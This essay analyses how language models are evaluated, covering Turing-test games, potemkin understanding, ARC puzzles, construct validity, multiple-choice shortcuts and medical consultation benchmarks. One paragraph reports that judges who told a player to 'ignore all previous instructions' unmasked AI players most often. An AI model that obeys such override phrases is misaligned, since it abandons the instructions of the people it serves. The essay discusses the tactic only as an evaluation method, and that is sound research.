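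It also matters whether the model or a person worked out how to sound human. Bergen says in the UC San Diego release that models may be able to appear human without being able to figure out what that takes. The Finnish experiment gives some evidence that newer models can figure it out. Segersven and Henttonen described the study to the model and asked it to write the prompt. It recommended short and sometimes incomplete sentences, memory lapses and a little sarcasm, and warned against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly approval. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. Thirty-six games are too few to show that such a prompt works as well as one written by people, but the model had a good idea of what would reveal it as a machine.

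The objection comes with a largely mistaken prediction that the first machines to pass would be good at chatting and little else. Their plans, for example, would sound sensible but fail. In fact, general-purpose LLMs also translate news as well as some professionals and diagnose many difficult scans. But we know this from tests of translation and radiology, and could not have learned it from five minutes of small talk. The objection is therefore still a good reason not to infer wide ability from a pass alone.

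One remedy is to set tasks that the developers could not have prepared for and to keep them secret until the test. Judges can also try something unexpected during a conversation. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the most accurate judges were those who typed something bizarre or told the player to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried this, and they may have been better at the game anyway. An experiment that assigned these tactics to judges at random could test whether they work, though the result might no longer hold once developers train models against them.

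## Defining a concept and using it

Dennett thought a few well-chosen questions could replace a long interrogation, and school exams rely on the same idea. A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will usually assume the pupil could also recognise one, write one and fix a faulty one. People generalise about machines in the same way. According to MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people*, someone who sees an LLM answer questions about matrix inversion might also assume it can do simple arithmetic.

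In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked when a few right answers justify concluding that someone understands a concept. They argue that the inference works for people because human misunderstandings are few and structured. A pupil who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner who knows the common mistakes can write questions that catch them, so a short exam can test a concept with endless instances.

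### Keystone questions

To make this precise, let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function f that labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). Only one interpretation, f\*, is correct. People hold only some of the possible interpretations, and F_h is the set of those they do hold. A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of texts such that

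if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who gets every keystone right therefore has the whole concept right.

Suppose, to keep things simple, that people have only four ideas of what a haiku is. An examiner shows them two three-line poems about a car park and asks whether each is a haiku:

| Idea of a haiku | Poem with 5-7-5 syllables | Poem with 5-8-5 syllables |
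|---|---|---|
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | Yes | No |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | No | Yes |
| Any three-line poem | Yes | Yes |
| Any three-line poem about nature | No | No |

Only someone with the correct idea accepts the 5-7-5 poem and rejects the other. Neither poem would be enough by itself, so together they form a keystone set. A model might count syllables correctly in poems about towns but accept any three lines about the sea. It would pass this exam with the wrong concept. The examiner had no reason to include a poem about the sea, because no person makes that mistake.

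Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend, and they call each text that the model mislabels a *potemkin*. If F_l is the set of interpretations that LLMs can have, keystones are a valid test for LLMs when F_l = F_h. This condition is stronger than necessary, because the test is still valid if models have interpretations that humans don't, as long as each wrong one fails at least one keystone.

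Even a model with potemkin understanding can earn its exam score fairly and, as with Shieber's random conversations, should do about as well on other questions from the same source. But examiners also want to infer from the score what else a person can do with the concept, and they can do this only because they know what mistakes people make.

### Models that defined concepts but misapplied them

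Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as their keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and found 94.2% of them correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could also use it:

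| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generate | Construct a game in which certain players have a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the error rate for classification so that 1 would correspond to chance, since guessing yes or no is right half the time. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified only 27.5% of the examples. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this scaling inflates the numbers. But the researchers doubled only the classification rate, and the post halves all three, so it understates the failures in generation and editing.

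Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the generation tasks and Qwen2-VL failed 62%. Some failures look odd in a system that can define the concept. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

Asking for a single definition is a short test, so the researchers simulated longer ones in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. Lengthening the test helped only modestly. But ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard. Someone with an independent 95% chance of answering each question correctly would meet it in only 60% of attempts.

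The researchers' other procedure needs no human markers. A model answers a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. If the answer is right, the model writes five related questions and answers them, then marks each answer in a separate query. It also writes and marks slightly wrong answers, so that a model can't do well by approving everything. In one case, Claude wrote a question about how two people are related if the grandfather of one person's father was the brother of the grandfather of the other person's mother. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong.

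When the mark differs from the expected one, the model has made a mistake in either the answer or the marking. If it gets an answer wrong and then approves it, the procedure misses both mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore call the result a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. The bound averaged 0.62 across nine models. This figure is again doubled, so the mark differed from the expected one in 31% of cases.

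This is a lower bound on how often a model slips in at least one of two steps, and its answers could be wrong less often than that. If a model makes a mistake with probability p in each step, independently, the answer and the mark will clash with probability

2p(1 − p)

This equals 31% when p is about 19%. Some of the mistakes may also be slips or come from ambiguous questions, which would not show that the model misunderstands the concept.

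### How people do on such tasks

None of these tasks had a human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the worry that people might also fail with examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. These examples can show that some of the failures are strange, but not that people would misclassify fewer than 27.5% of the items. The items were not all easy. To test knowledge of psychological biases, the researchers used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired behavioural scientists to supply the answer key.

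The LessWrong post also questions whether a correct definition shows understanding even in people, because students can memorise definitions for an exam. Research on mathematics teaching supports this doubt by distinguishing the definition a student can state from the student's *concept image*, the pictures, examples and properties the student associates with the concept. Students often rely on the image when they solve problems, even if it contradicts the definition. *Concept Image*, an essay on teaching calculus, describes a 1981 study by Tall and Vinner in which four students gave a correct formal definition and three of them applied it to the problems. Four students are far too few for a comparison with the models, although one failure in four is close to the models' error rate in classification.

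These findings are a bigger problem for the experiment than for the theory behind it. If people can state a definition and still misuse the concept, then a definition isn't a keystone, and examiners need to ask more questions. To show that models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't, researchers would have to give both the same exam and the same follow-up tasks. The theory is also flawed because it assigns each person or model one fixed interpretation of a concept. A student who uses one idea of a function in algebra and another in geometry doesn't have a single interpretation, and neither does a model that rejects its own examples.

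Models also make mistakes about definitions. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers subtly falsified definitions of technical terms and asked LLMs to judge them. Every model accepted 69 of the false definitions. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. One of these definitions described a standby component that takes over after a failure, but didn't specify that the primary component must be the one that fails. Sometimes a model identified the error while reasoning but still accepted the definition. The researchers concede that people would also find such changes hard to spot.

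### Grid puzzles and newer models

The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested are now well out of date. The closest thing to a repeat with 2026 models is *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid.

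A standard ARC score records only whether the final grid is right. Beger and colleagues added five tests of the rule behind each puzzle. A model had to write the rule as a computer program, judge five grid pairs as valid or invalid, invent a valid pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. On 400 public puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid 84% to 89% of the time, and two Chinese models did so 63% and 73% of the time. When the models had to pass all five added tests, their success rates fell to between 21% and 58%.

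The wider test also changed the ranking. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest standard score, at 63.4%, but passed all five added tests on 38.6% of the puzzles. MiniMax M2.5 had a higher standard score, at 72.9%, but passed all five on only 20.6%.

Some of the drop occurs because passing five tests is harder than passing one. A model with an 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five 44% of the time if its results were independent. Every model did better than this calculation would predict from its scores, since puzzles that are easy in one format tend to be easy in the others.

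Another part of the drop comes from unreliability. In two runs of the same evaluation, GPT-5.4 passed every test on 185 and 188 puzzles, but only 146 puzzles were fully passed both times. The researchers then retested it on 20 puzzles that it had fully passed. Giving it five different tests once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while giving it one test five times did so in 20.2%. Different tests therefore reveal some failures that repetition misses, but repeating one test would have exposed most of the failures anyway.

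Beger and colleagues conclude that models frequently contradict rules they have stated correctly. They report that when a model's program was correct but its answer on another test was wrong, the two agreed in only 21.1% of cases. Such low agreement is unsurprising, because a wrong answer has to conflict with a correct rule. The two can agree only when the program passes the puzzle's own examples but fails elsewhere. The frequency of wrong answers matters more. On the same 20 puzzles, GPT-5.4 passed all five tests in 70% of the new versions, and on 15 of the puzzles it failed at least one of the ten versions.

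On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. This is the most worrying result, because developers may have trained their models on the public puzzles. But the new puzzles were also harder, and the researchers did not measure how often people can pass all five tests. They only checked that at least one of two or three colleagues produced the right final grid for each puzzle. They also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort, so the scores probably understate what the models could do.

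Mancoridis and colleagues found that models stated definitions almost perfectly but had trouble applying them. In the grid puzzles, models often applied a rule correctly but couldn't write it down as a general program. One likely reason is that the models had seen many textbook definitions of concepts like the sunk cost fallacy, but had to work out the rule of each new grid puzzle from a few examples.

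### What a score is evidence of

Whether a definition or a finished grid shows understanding is a question of construct validity. Psychologists have disagreed about how to answer such questions since the 1950s, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the main accounts.

Nobody can observe a construct such as reasoning directly, so Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955 to define it by its *nomological network*, a set of stated relations between the construct, other constructs and things people can measure. For example, psychologists expect people with a diagnosis of depression to score high on a test of negative emotionality. If they don't, something is wrong with either the test or the theory. A test gains validity as more of these predictions come true.

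Messick, in 1989, and later Kane shifted the focus from the test itself to the conclusions people draw from it. Kane says that anyone who interprets a score has to set out the argument from the score to the claim and support each assumption with evidence. For a haiku exam, the argument might go from the marked answers to performance on other exam questions, and then to writing and judging haikus outside the exam. Mancoridis and colleagues dispute the last step because it assumes that no one who passes has potemkin understanding.

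In 2004, Borsboom called for a simpler and stricter standard, under which a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and causes differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this standard because heat makes the mercury expand. For a test to measure reasoning in an LLM, the LLM would need some internal state that amounts to reasoning and affects its answers. Freiesleben thinks researchers can't yet show this, because studies of models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or facts about Paris.

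Kane's approach is the most useful of these for interpreting a published score, because it allows the same evidence to support one claim and not another. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues apply it to AI in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025). They distinguish a *criterion*, which evaluators can measure directly, from a *construct*, which evaluators can't. Solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can also solve textbook linear algebra exercises. It is much weaker evidence of human-level mathematical reasoning, a broad construct that Olympiad problems sample only in part.

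Benchmark designers often skip this work. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. Only 53% came with evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reusing human exams can also bring in features that made sense only for people. A competition that bans calculators, for instance, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

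### Whether to give models human tests

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) objects more generally to using human tests on AI models. Psychologists develop a test by trying it on a particular population and checking how the answers relate to the trait it is meant to measure. A model can get a score on the same test, but the score may not mean the same thing. The researchers compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot is dead.

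They explain the problem with a standard model of test answers:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here X_i is the score on question i, ξ is the trait, α_i is a constant for the question and ε_i is noise. The number λ_i gives the strength of the link between the trait and the answer. Two groups can be compared fairly only if the test has *measurement invariance*, which means that people or models with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to:

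F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

A correct definition may fail this condition. A pupil's ability to define a concept probably depends a good deal on understanding it, but a model's may depend mainly on how often the definition appeared in the training text. If so, λ_i is small for the model, and the same mark is weaker evidence of understanding.

A program can match the human average on a personality test without having a personality. These tests usually ask for a rating from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring of some questions, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for extraversion. A program that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on a normal question and 2 on a reversed one. With equal numbers of each, it averages 3. Sühr and colleagues cite human averages between 2.89 and 3.66, so the program's score would look like an ordinary person's.

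Their title calls for more than their argument supports. If a hospital wants to know whether a model can answer medical exam questions, the exam is the right test, whatever trait it measures in people. The researchers accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models and that comparisons with people can be informative. Their argument is strongest against reports that infer a human trait, such as intelligence or personality, from a test score alone.

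The tests they would prefer face practical problems, some of which they point out themselves. To calibrate a test, psychologists draw a sample from a population, but it isn't clear what the population of LLMs is. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals. New models also appear so quickly that a test could be out of date before anyone finished validating it.

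Freiesleben would rather start from human psychology, because readers will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense whatever a benchmark's designers intend. He recommends that researchers write out a nomological network before they build any test. They could begin with a well-supported theory of human abilities that divides reasoning into narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or judging a syllogism, and relates it to other abilities. The theory predicts that models with high reasoning scores will also have good working memory, the capacity to keep information in mind while using it. It also predicts that reasoning scores will be largely unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the data contradict these predictions, researchers have to revise the tests or the theory, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first.

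We can run a small version of this check on data from Mancoridis and colleagues. Besides the lower-bound procedure, they measured *incoherence* by asking a model for an example of a concept and later asking whether that example fit the concept. If all their measures reflect poor understanding, models that do badly on one should tend to do badly on the others. Across the seven models that took every test, the lower-bound rate rises with failures in classification, generation and editing, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.69. But incoherence falls as these failures rise, with correlations between −0.29 and −0.72. GPT-4o was the most incoherent model, yet it failed less often than average on all three tasks.

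With seven models, none of these correlations is statistically significant. Still, they give no support to the claim by Mancoridis and colleagues that incoherence helps explain why models misapply concepts. Even a positive correlation wouldn't establish the claim because, as Sühr and colleagues point out, two benchmarks can correlate because larger models with more training data do better on both. The same problem affects the correlations between benchmarks discussed later.

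### Broad success as evidence of understanding

These researchers mean different things by "understanding". In the formal account of Mancoridis and colleagues, a person or model understands a concept only if it gets every possible case right. Taken literally, this would mean hardly anyone understands what a haiku is, since most people will eventually miscount a syllable. Beger and colleagues set a more practical standard, the ability to use a rule in several ways. Others, like Block with his lookup machine, think behaviour is not enough. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls the view that LLMs have at least some mental states *inflationism*, and the view that they have none *deflationism*.

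*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Nature commentary by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), makes the best recent case for judging models by their behaviour. They argue that we should judge machines by the same kind of evidence that we use for people. We consider other people intelligent without looking inside their heads, and we don't change our minds when they make mistakes. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

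They look for increasingly demanding evidence rather than relying on a single test, as Johnson explains in an article for the University of California. The lowest level requires adequate conversation and basic literacy. The expert level requires gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. In their view, leading LLMs had reached the expert level by early 2026.

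Marcus replies in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on individual tasks, many of them well known, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. He also accuses Chen and colleagues of changing the term's historical meaning. The first objection is stronger against a single benchmark than against a wide range of different successes. But it is unclear how much a wide range strengthens the evidence, for reasons that basic probability theory explains.

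A success multiplies the odds that a system has an ability by

P(success | ability) / P(success | no ability)

Suppose a pupil and a model each have a 50% chance of understanding a concept, and would define it correctly if they did. If one in ten pupils who don't understand it can still recite the definition, a correct answer raises the probability that the pupil understands to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%. If nine in ten models that don't understand it can recite the definition, a correct answer raises the probability only to 1/(1 + 0.9), or 53%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same answer can be much weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a pupil.

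Many successes can add up to strong evidence even when each one is weak. Ten successes that each double the odds that a system has an ability would together multiply those odds by 1,024. This works only if a system without the ability would have to get lucky separately each time. If one shortcut, such as recalling similar text, works on all ten tasks, the ten successes are little more evidence than one. Chen and colleagues therefore need tasks that are different enough to rule out a common shortcut, and new enough that a model could not have memorised the answers.

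*AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) examines a much more sceptical rule that some scientists recommend, under which behaviour is evidence of a cognitive ability only if some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. The ratio above would be exactly 1 for any system without that feature, however hard the task. This may be nearly right for textbook definitions, but it's hard to believe for new problems, where a system without the ability should fail more often.

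Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to design tasks of this kind in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described the rules of invented languages to five models without examples of correct output. The rules went against common patterns in ordinary text, so a model that merely continued familiar patterns would tend to get them wrong. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. The researchers conclude that LLMs can work with the meaning of an instruction, but don't claim that the models understand it as people do.

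These results are compatible with potemkin understanding. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single field. Such a model could be generally intelligent in Chen and colleagues' sense and still interpret concepts in ways that no person does. Its successes would be genuine, but examiners could not use their knowledge of human mistakes to predict where it would fail.

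## Passing medical exams and questioning patients

People who sit Japan's national medical exam have completed six years of medical school, where they learned to examine and question patients. The exam can therefore focus on knowledge, which is easy to mark. A language model can sit the same exam without having practiced on patients, so its score is weaker evidence that it could do a doctor's work.

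In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2025 the exam papers of 2019 and 2025, which had 793 usable questions in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97.2% right, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%, and the differences are not significant. All four would have passed both papers. About 90% of Japanese medical students pass in an average year. On the hardest questions, which fewer than 70% of students get right, the models scored between 87% and 93%.

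Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the scores, because the health ministry released the 2025 questions after the training data of all four models ended, and no model did significantly worse on that exam than on the older one. The scores are good evidence that the models know a great deal of medicine. The models' mistakes included confusing left and right on X-rays and CT scans, and misjudging what to do first in a complicated case.

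### Correcting for guesses

Candidates in a multiple-choice exam can pick the right option without knowing the answer. Suppose a candidate knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. With m options per question, the expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/m

Solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With four options, a score of 70% corresponds to knowing the answers to (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%, of the questions. The candidate guesses at the other 40% and gets a quarter of them right, which adds ten points. With five options, a score of 95.6% corresponds to knowing 94.5% of the answers, so blind guessing can have added only about a point to the Japanese scores.

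The formula assumes that a candidate either knows the answer or has no idea. Someone who can always rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, so a score of 70% would mean they know only 40% of the answers. Candidates with firm misconceptions do worse than chance on some questions, so the formula can also underestimate what they know.

### Answering without seeing the question

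The options themselves can reveal the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU, which includes questions from the US medical licensing exam, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On a picture-based benchmark with ten options per question, it was right 51% of the time without seeing the question or the picture.

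Adding more options can make this worse. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's four options to ten, using a language model to write the extra wrong ones. That cuts the chance of a lucky guess to 10%, but the small model still got 41% without seeing the question. After correction for guessing, its score is 19% on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro. The language model's wrong options were apparently easy to recognise.

These results show that a model can choose the correct answer without the knowledge the question was meant to test. They do not measure how much shortcuts inflate ordinary scores. The small model was trained specifically to exploit the options, and without that training it got only 23% on MMLU-Pro. A model that can read the question may also not need the shortcut.

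Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *BenchMarker* that answering a multiple-choice question without seeing it is not always a fault. In their example, the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for the right reason.

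To separate the two, *BenchMarker* has three strong models answer from the options alone and guess the question. It flags a shortcut if they choose correctly but their guess does not match the real question. On 271 items, it agreed with a human annotator 82% of the time about whether the questions matched. The toolkit also looks for badly written questions and questions already online. Balepur and colleagues found such flaws mainly in questions written by crowdworkers or computer programs, and less often in exams written by teachers, so licensing exams are probably among the better multiple-choice tests.

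Their distinction is reasonable for judging whether a question is well made, but it matters less for predicting how a model would do in a clinic. Inferring the question from the options takes knowledge, but patients do not provide a list of possible diagnoses that includes the correct one.

One remedy is to remove the options. In *answer matching*, a model sees only the question and writes its own answer, and a second model decides whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, where software can check a free answer reliably. They measured each method's agreement with the software on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Multiple-choice marking scored only 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they could not solve without seeing the options. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with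 a very small model as the matcher.

The reference answer makes grading much easier for the second model. A far larger model reached an agreement of 0.72 when it judged the answers without a reference, and 0.98 with one. Switching from multiple choice to answer matching also changed the ranking of several models. The method needs questions with one clear answer, so it cannot use a question such as "Which of the following is true?" unless someone rewrites it.

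### Replacing the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the multiple-choice format but took away the right answer. They sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option really was correct, which left 68 questions. Six models answered both versions:

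| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The article's table and text give different figures for the three models in the middle. The figures here are from the table. The text gives drops of 26.5 points for GPT-4o, 33.8 for Claude and 36.8 for Gemini. In both, the two reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) fell least.

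Bedi and colleagues suggest that the models match patterns in their training data instead of reasoning about the patient. If a model has learned that a description usually goes with a particular answer, it has little basis for choosing once that answer is missing. A model that had worked out the diagnosis should be able to rule out all the remaining options.

Blind guessing cannot explain the drops in score, because both versions had the same number of options and a guesser would do equally well on each. But there are at least two other good explanations. The first is that models may avoid "none of the above" for non-medical reasons. That option is seldom right in most exams, and a model trained on thousands of exam questions has probably learned this. *BenchMarker* uses guidelines for question writers that advise against the option because it can mislead candidates.

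The second is that the new version is a harder task. A candidate can answer the original by finding the best option, even if several are defensible, but in the new version has to decide that every remaining option is bad enough to reject. That is hard to judge when the question asks for the most suitable next step and the second-best step is still listed. The clinician's check should have removed the worst cases, but it relied on one person's opinion, and the loss of 32 questions suggests that such cases were common.

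In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on medical questions that the models had already answered correctly. When the researchers shuffled the options, the large models mostly kept to the right answer, which counts against the idea that they had memorised option letters, but the small models often chose a wrong one. All eight models had serious trouble when no listed answer was right. When the instructions mentioned that possibility but the list of options did not, most models handled fewer than 40% of these questions consistently.

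Neither study tested people. Wen and colleagues expect people to cope well with most of these changes, but say that adding "none of the above" next to the right answer would confuse many candidates because of habits learned from exams.

Answer matching could help to decide between the explanations if a researcher asked the same 68 questions without options. If a model then gives the original right answer but still rejects "None of the other answers" in the multiple-choice version, it has the medical knowledge and its error comes from the multiple-choice format. A model that cannot produce the answer relied on seeing it among the options. Bedi and colleagues did not include this test, and the models they tested are now well out of date.

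### When the model has to ask

Even a question without answer options usually comes with a summary of the case. Somebody has already questioned the patient, chosen the tests and left out most of what turned out to be irrelevant. In *Hx2Dx*, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (November 2026) measured how much models depend on this help. The name comes from doctors' shorthand for a patient's history (Hx) and diagnosis (Dx).

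The simulated consultations are based on 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model under test plays the doctor and starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It can then question the patient, request an examination or test, or give a final diagnosis. A second model plays the patient from a script and answers only what the doctor asks. Test results, including scans, come from the original report, and if the real doctors never did a test, the model is told that it is unavailable. After 50 questions and requests, the model has to give its diagnosis.

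Each model also diagnosed the same cases with the whole script and every test result in a single prompt. The accuracy figures count partly correct diagnoses, which identify the right kind of disease but not the specific one. Size is in billions of adjustable numbers, where the developer has disclosed it:

| Model | Size | Accuracy with the full case | Accuracy when it had to ask | Fall in points | Accuracy from GLM's interviews |
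|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | – | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 321 | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 763 | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | – | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 8 | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 | 44.9% |

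Every model did much worse when it had to question the patient than when it was given the full case. GPT-6 Luna was the best of the seven with the full case but came third when questioning patients, so someone who chose a model by its full-case score would not have picked the best one for that task.

Asking more questions did not by itself improve accuracy. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma both used nearly all of their 50 turns, but their accuracy differed by 22 points. Consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than successful ones, and for most models they were slightly longer.

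A model can fail in a consultation because it never obtains the important facts or because it misinterprets them. To separate these causes, Ravenda and colleagues took the interviews by GLM 5.3 Flash, the most accurate model in the consultations, and had the other models make a diagnosis from GLM's questions, the patient's answers and the test results, with GLM's own diagnoses removed. All of them did better than with their own interviews. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 32.5 points to 11.4, and GPT-6 Luna did at least as well with GLM's interviews as GLM itself.

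Ravenda and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is gathering information, not reasoning about it. This conclusion fits the weakest models best. With questions from GLM, the best interviewer, Llama 4 Scout recovered 71% of the accuracy it had lost, but GPT-6 Luna recovered only 24% and DeepSeek 15%. The rest of the loss remained partly because GLM had also missed important facts.

The separation is also incomplete. GLM's interviews included its written descriptions of the scans, so a weaker model received some of GLM's interpretation along with the evidence. Choosing a good question takes reasoning too, because the doctor has to know which diseases are still possible and what would tell them apart.

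The full case lists only the tests that the real doctors thought worth doing, so a model that sees a biopsy of a particular organ can infer what they suspected. This selection provides hints, as the options in an exam do. Part of the fall in performance comes from losing these hints, so the fall makes the models look worse at interviewing than they are.

No doctors took the test, so it doesn't show that models question patients worse than people do. The cases are unusually difficult, and doctors would presumably also lose accuracy if they had to reconstruct them from one sentence. The same small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, played the patient and graded the diagnoses. The models under test were mostly small or came from developers' faster, cheaper "Flash" lines, and Ravenda and colleagues say that larger reasoning models still need testing. The results are good evidence that accuracy on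 complete cases is a poor guide to interviewing skill, but they are not good evidence of how well the strongest models interview.

Oh, Park and Kim (2025), in *AutoMedic*, propose to combine the two abilities in one score. Their program turns ordinary exam questions into simulated consultations and multiplies a model's accuracy in conversation by the share of its exam accuracy that it keeps:

score = conversation accuracy × (conversation accuracy / exam accuracy)

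The formula can give a model a higher score for doing worse on the exam. Suppose two models both get half of the consultations right, but one gets 80% on the exam and the other 60%. The formula gives the first 31% and the second 42%. Reporting the two accuracies separately, as Ravenda and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

### Comparing AI with doctors over text chat

The best evidence that AI can question patients well comes from Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language model trained to hold diagnostic conversations, partly by playing both doctor and patient. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) compared it with 20 primary care physicians in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*. In each of 159 scenarios, an actor playing a patient chatted by text with AMIE and with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was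 which. Specialists then rated the conversations and the lists of possible diagnoses.

AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and its first choice was right significantly more often. The specialists rated AMIE above the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including empathy.

Tu and colleagues also had AMIE make diagnoses from the doctors' conversations. An automated grader found these about as accurate as the diagnoses AMIE made from its own conversations, and found both sets more accurate than the doctors' diagnoses. Apparently, AMIE and the doctors had obtained equally useful information, but AMIE had interpreted it better.

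This result and the one in *Hx2Dx* can both be true because the studies used different baselines. Ravenda and colleagues compared each model's accuracy when it had to ask for facts with its accuracy when it was given all of them. Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with doctors who also had to ask. A model can lose a third of its accuracy by having to ask and still learn as much from a patient as a doctor does. AMIE was also trained for this task, unlike the general-purpose models in *Hx2Dx*, and its scenarios may have been easier.

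The doctors had to question patients by text, which was unfamiliar to them. Doctors normally question patients in person, by telephone or by video, and use text mainly for small matters such as repeat prescriptions. The doctors in the study had two practice sessions with the chat program, which Tu and colleagues do not regard as proper training. Over text they could not hear a patient hesitate, see that someone was in pain, or reassure anyone by tone of voice. AMIE had never been able to do any of these things, so being restricted to text did not put it at a disadvantage.

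A text chat also favours whoever writes quickly. AMIE's replies were much longer and better organised than the doctors', and Tu and colleagues suggest that this may have made it seem to have spent more time on each patient. Some of its lead on empathy could therefore come from typing speed. Its lead in diagnosis is harder to explain this way, because AMIE also diagnosed more accurately than the doctors when it worked from the doctors' interviews. But a doctor busy typing may also think less clearly about the case.

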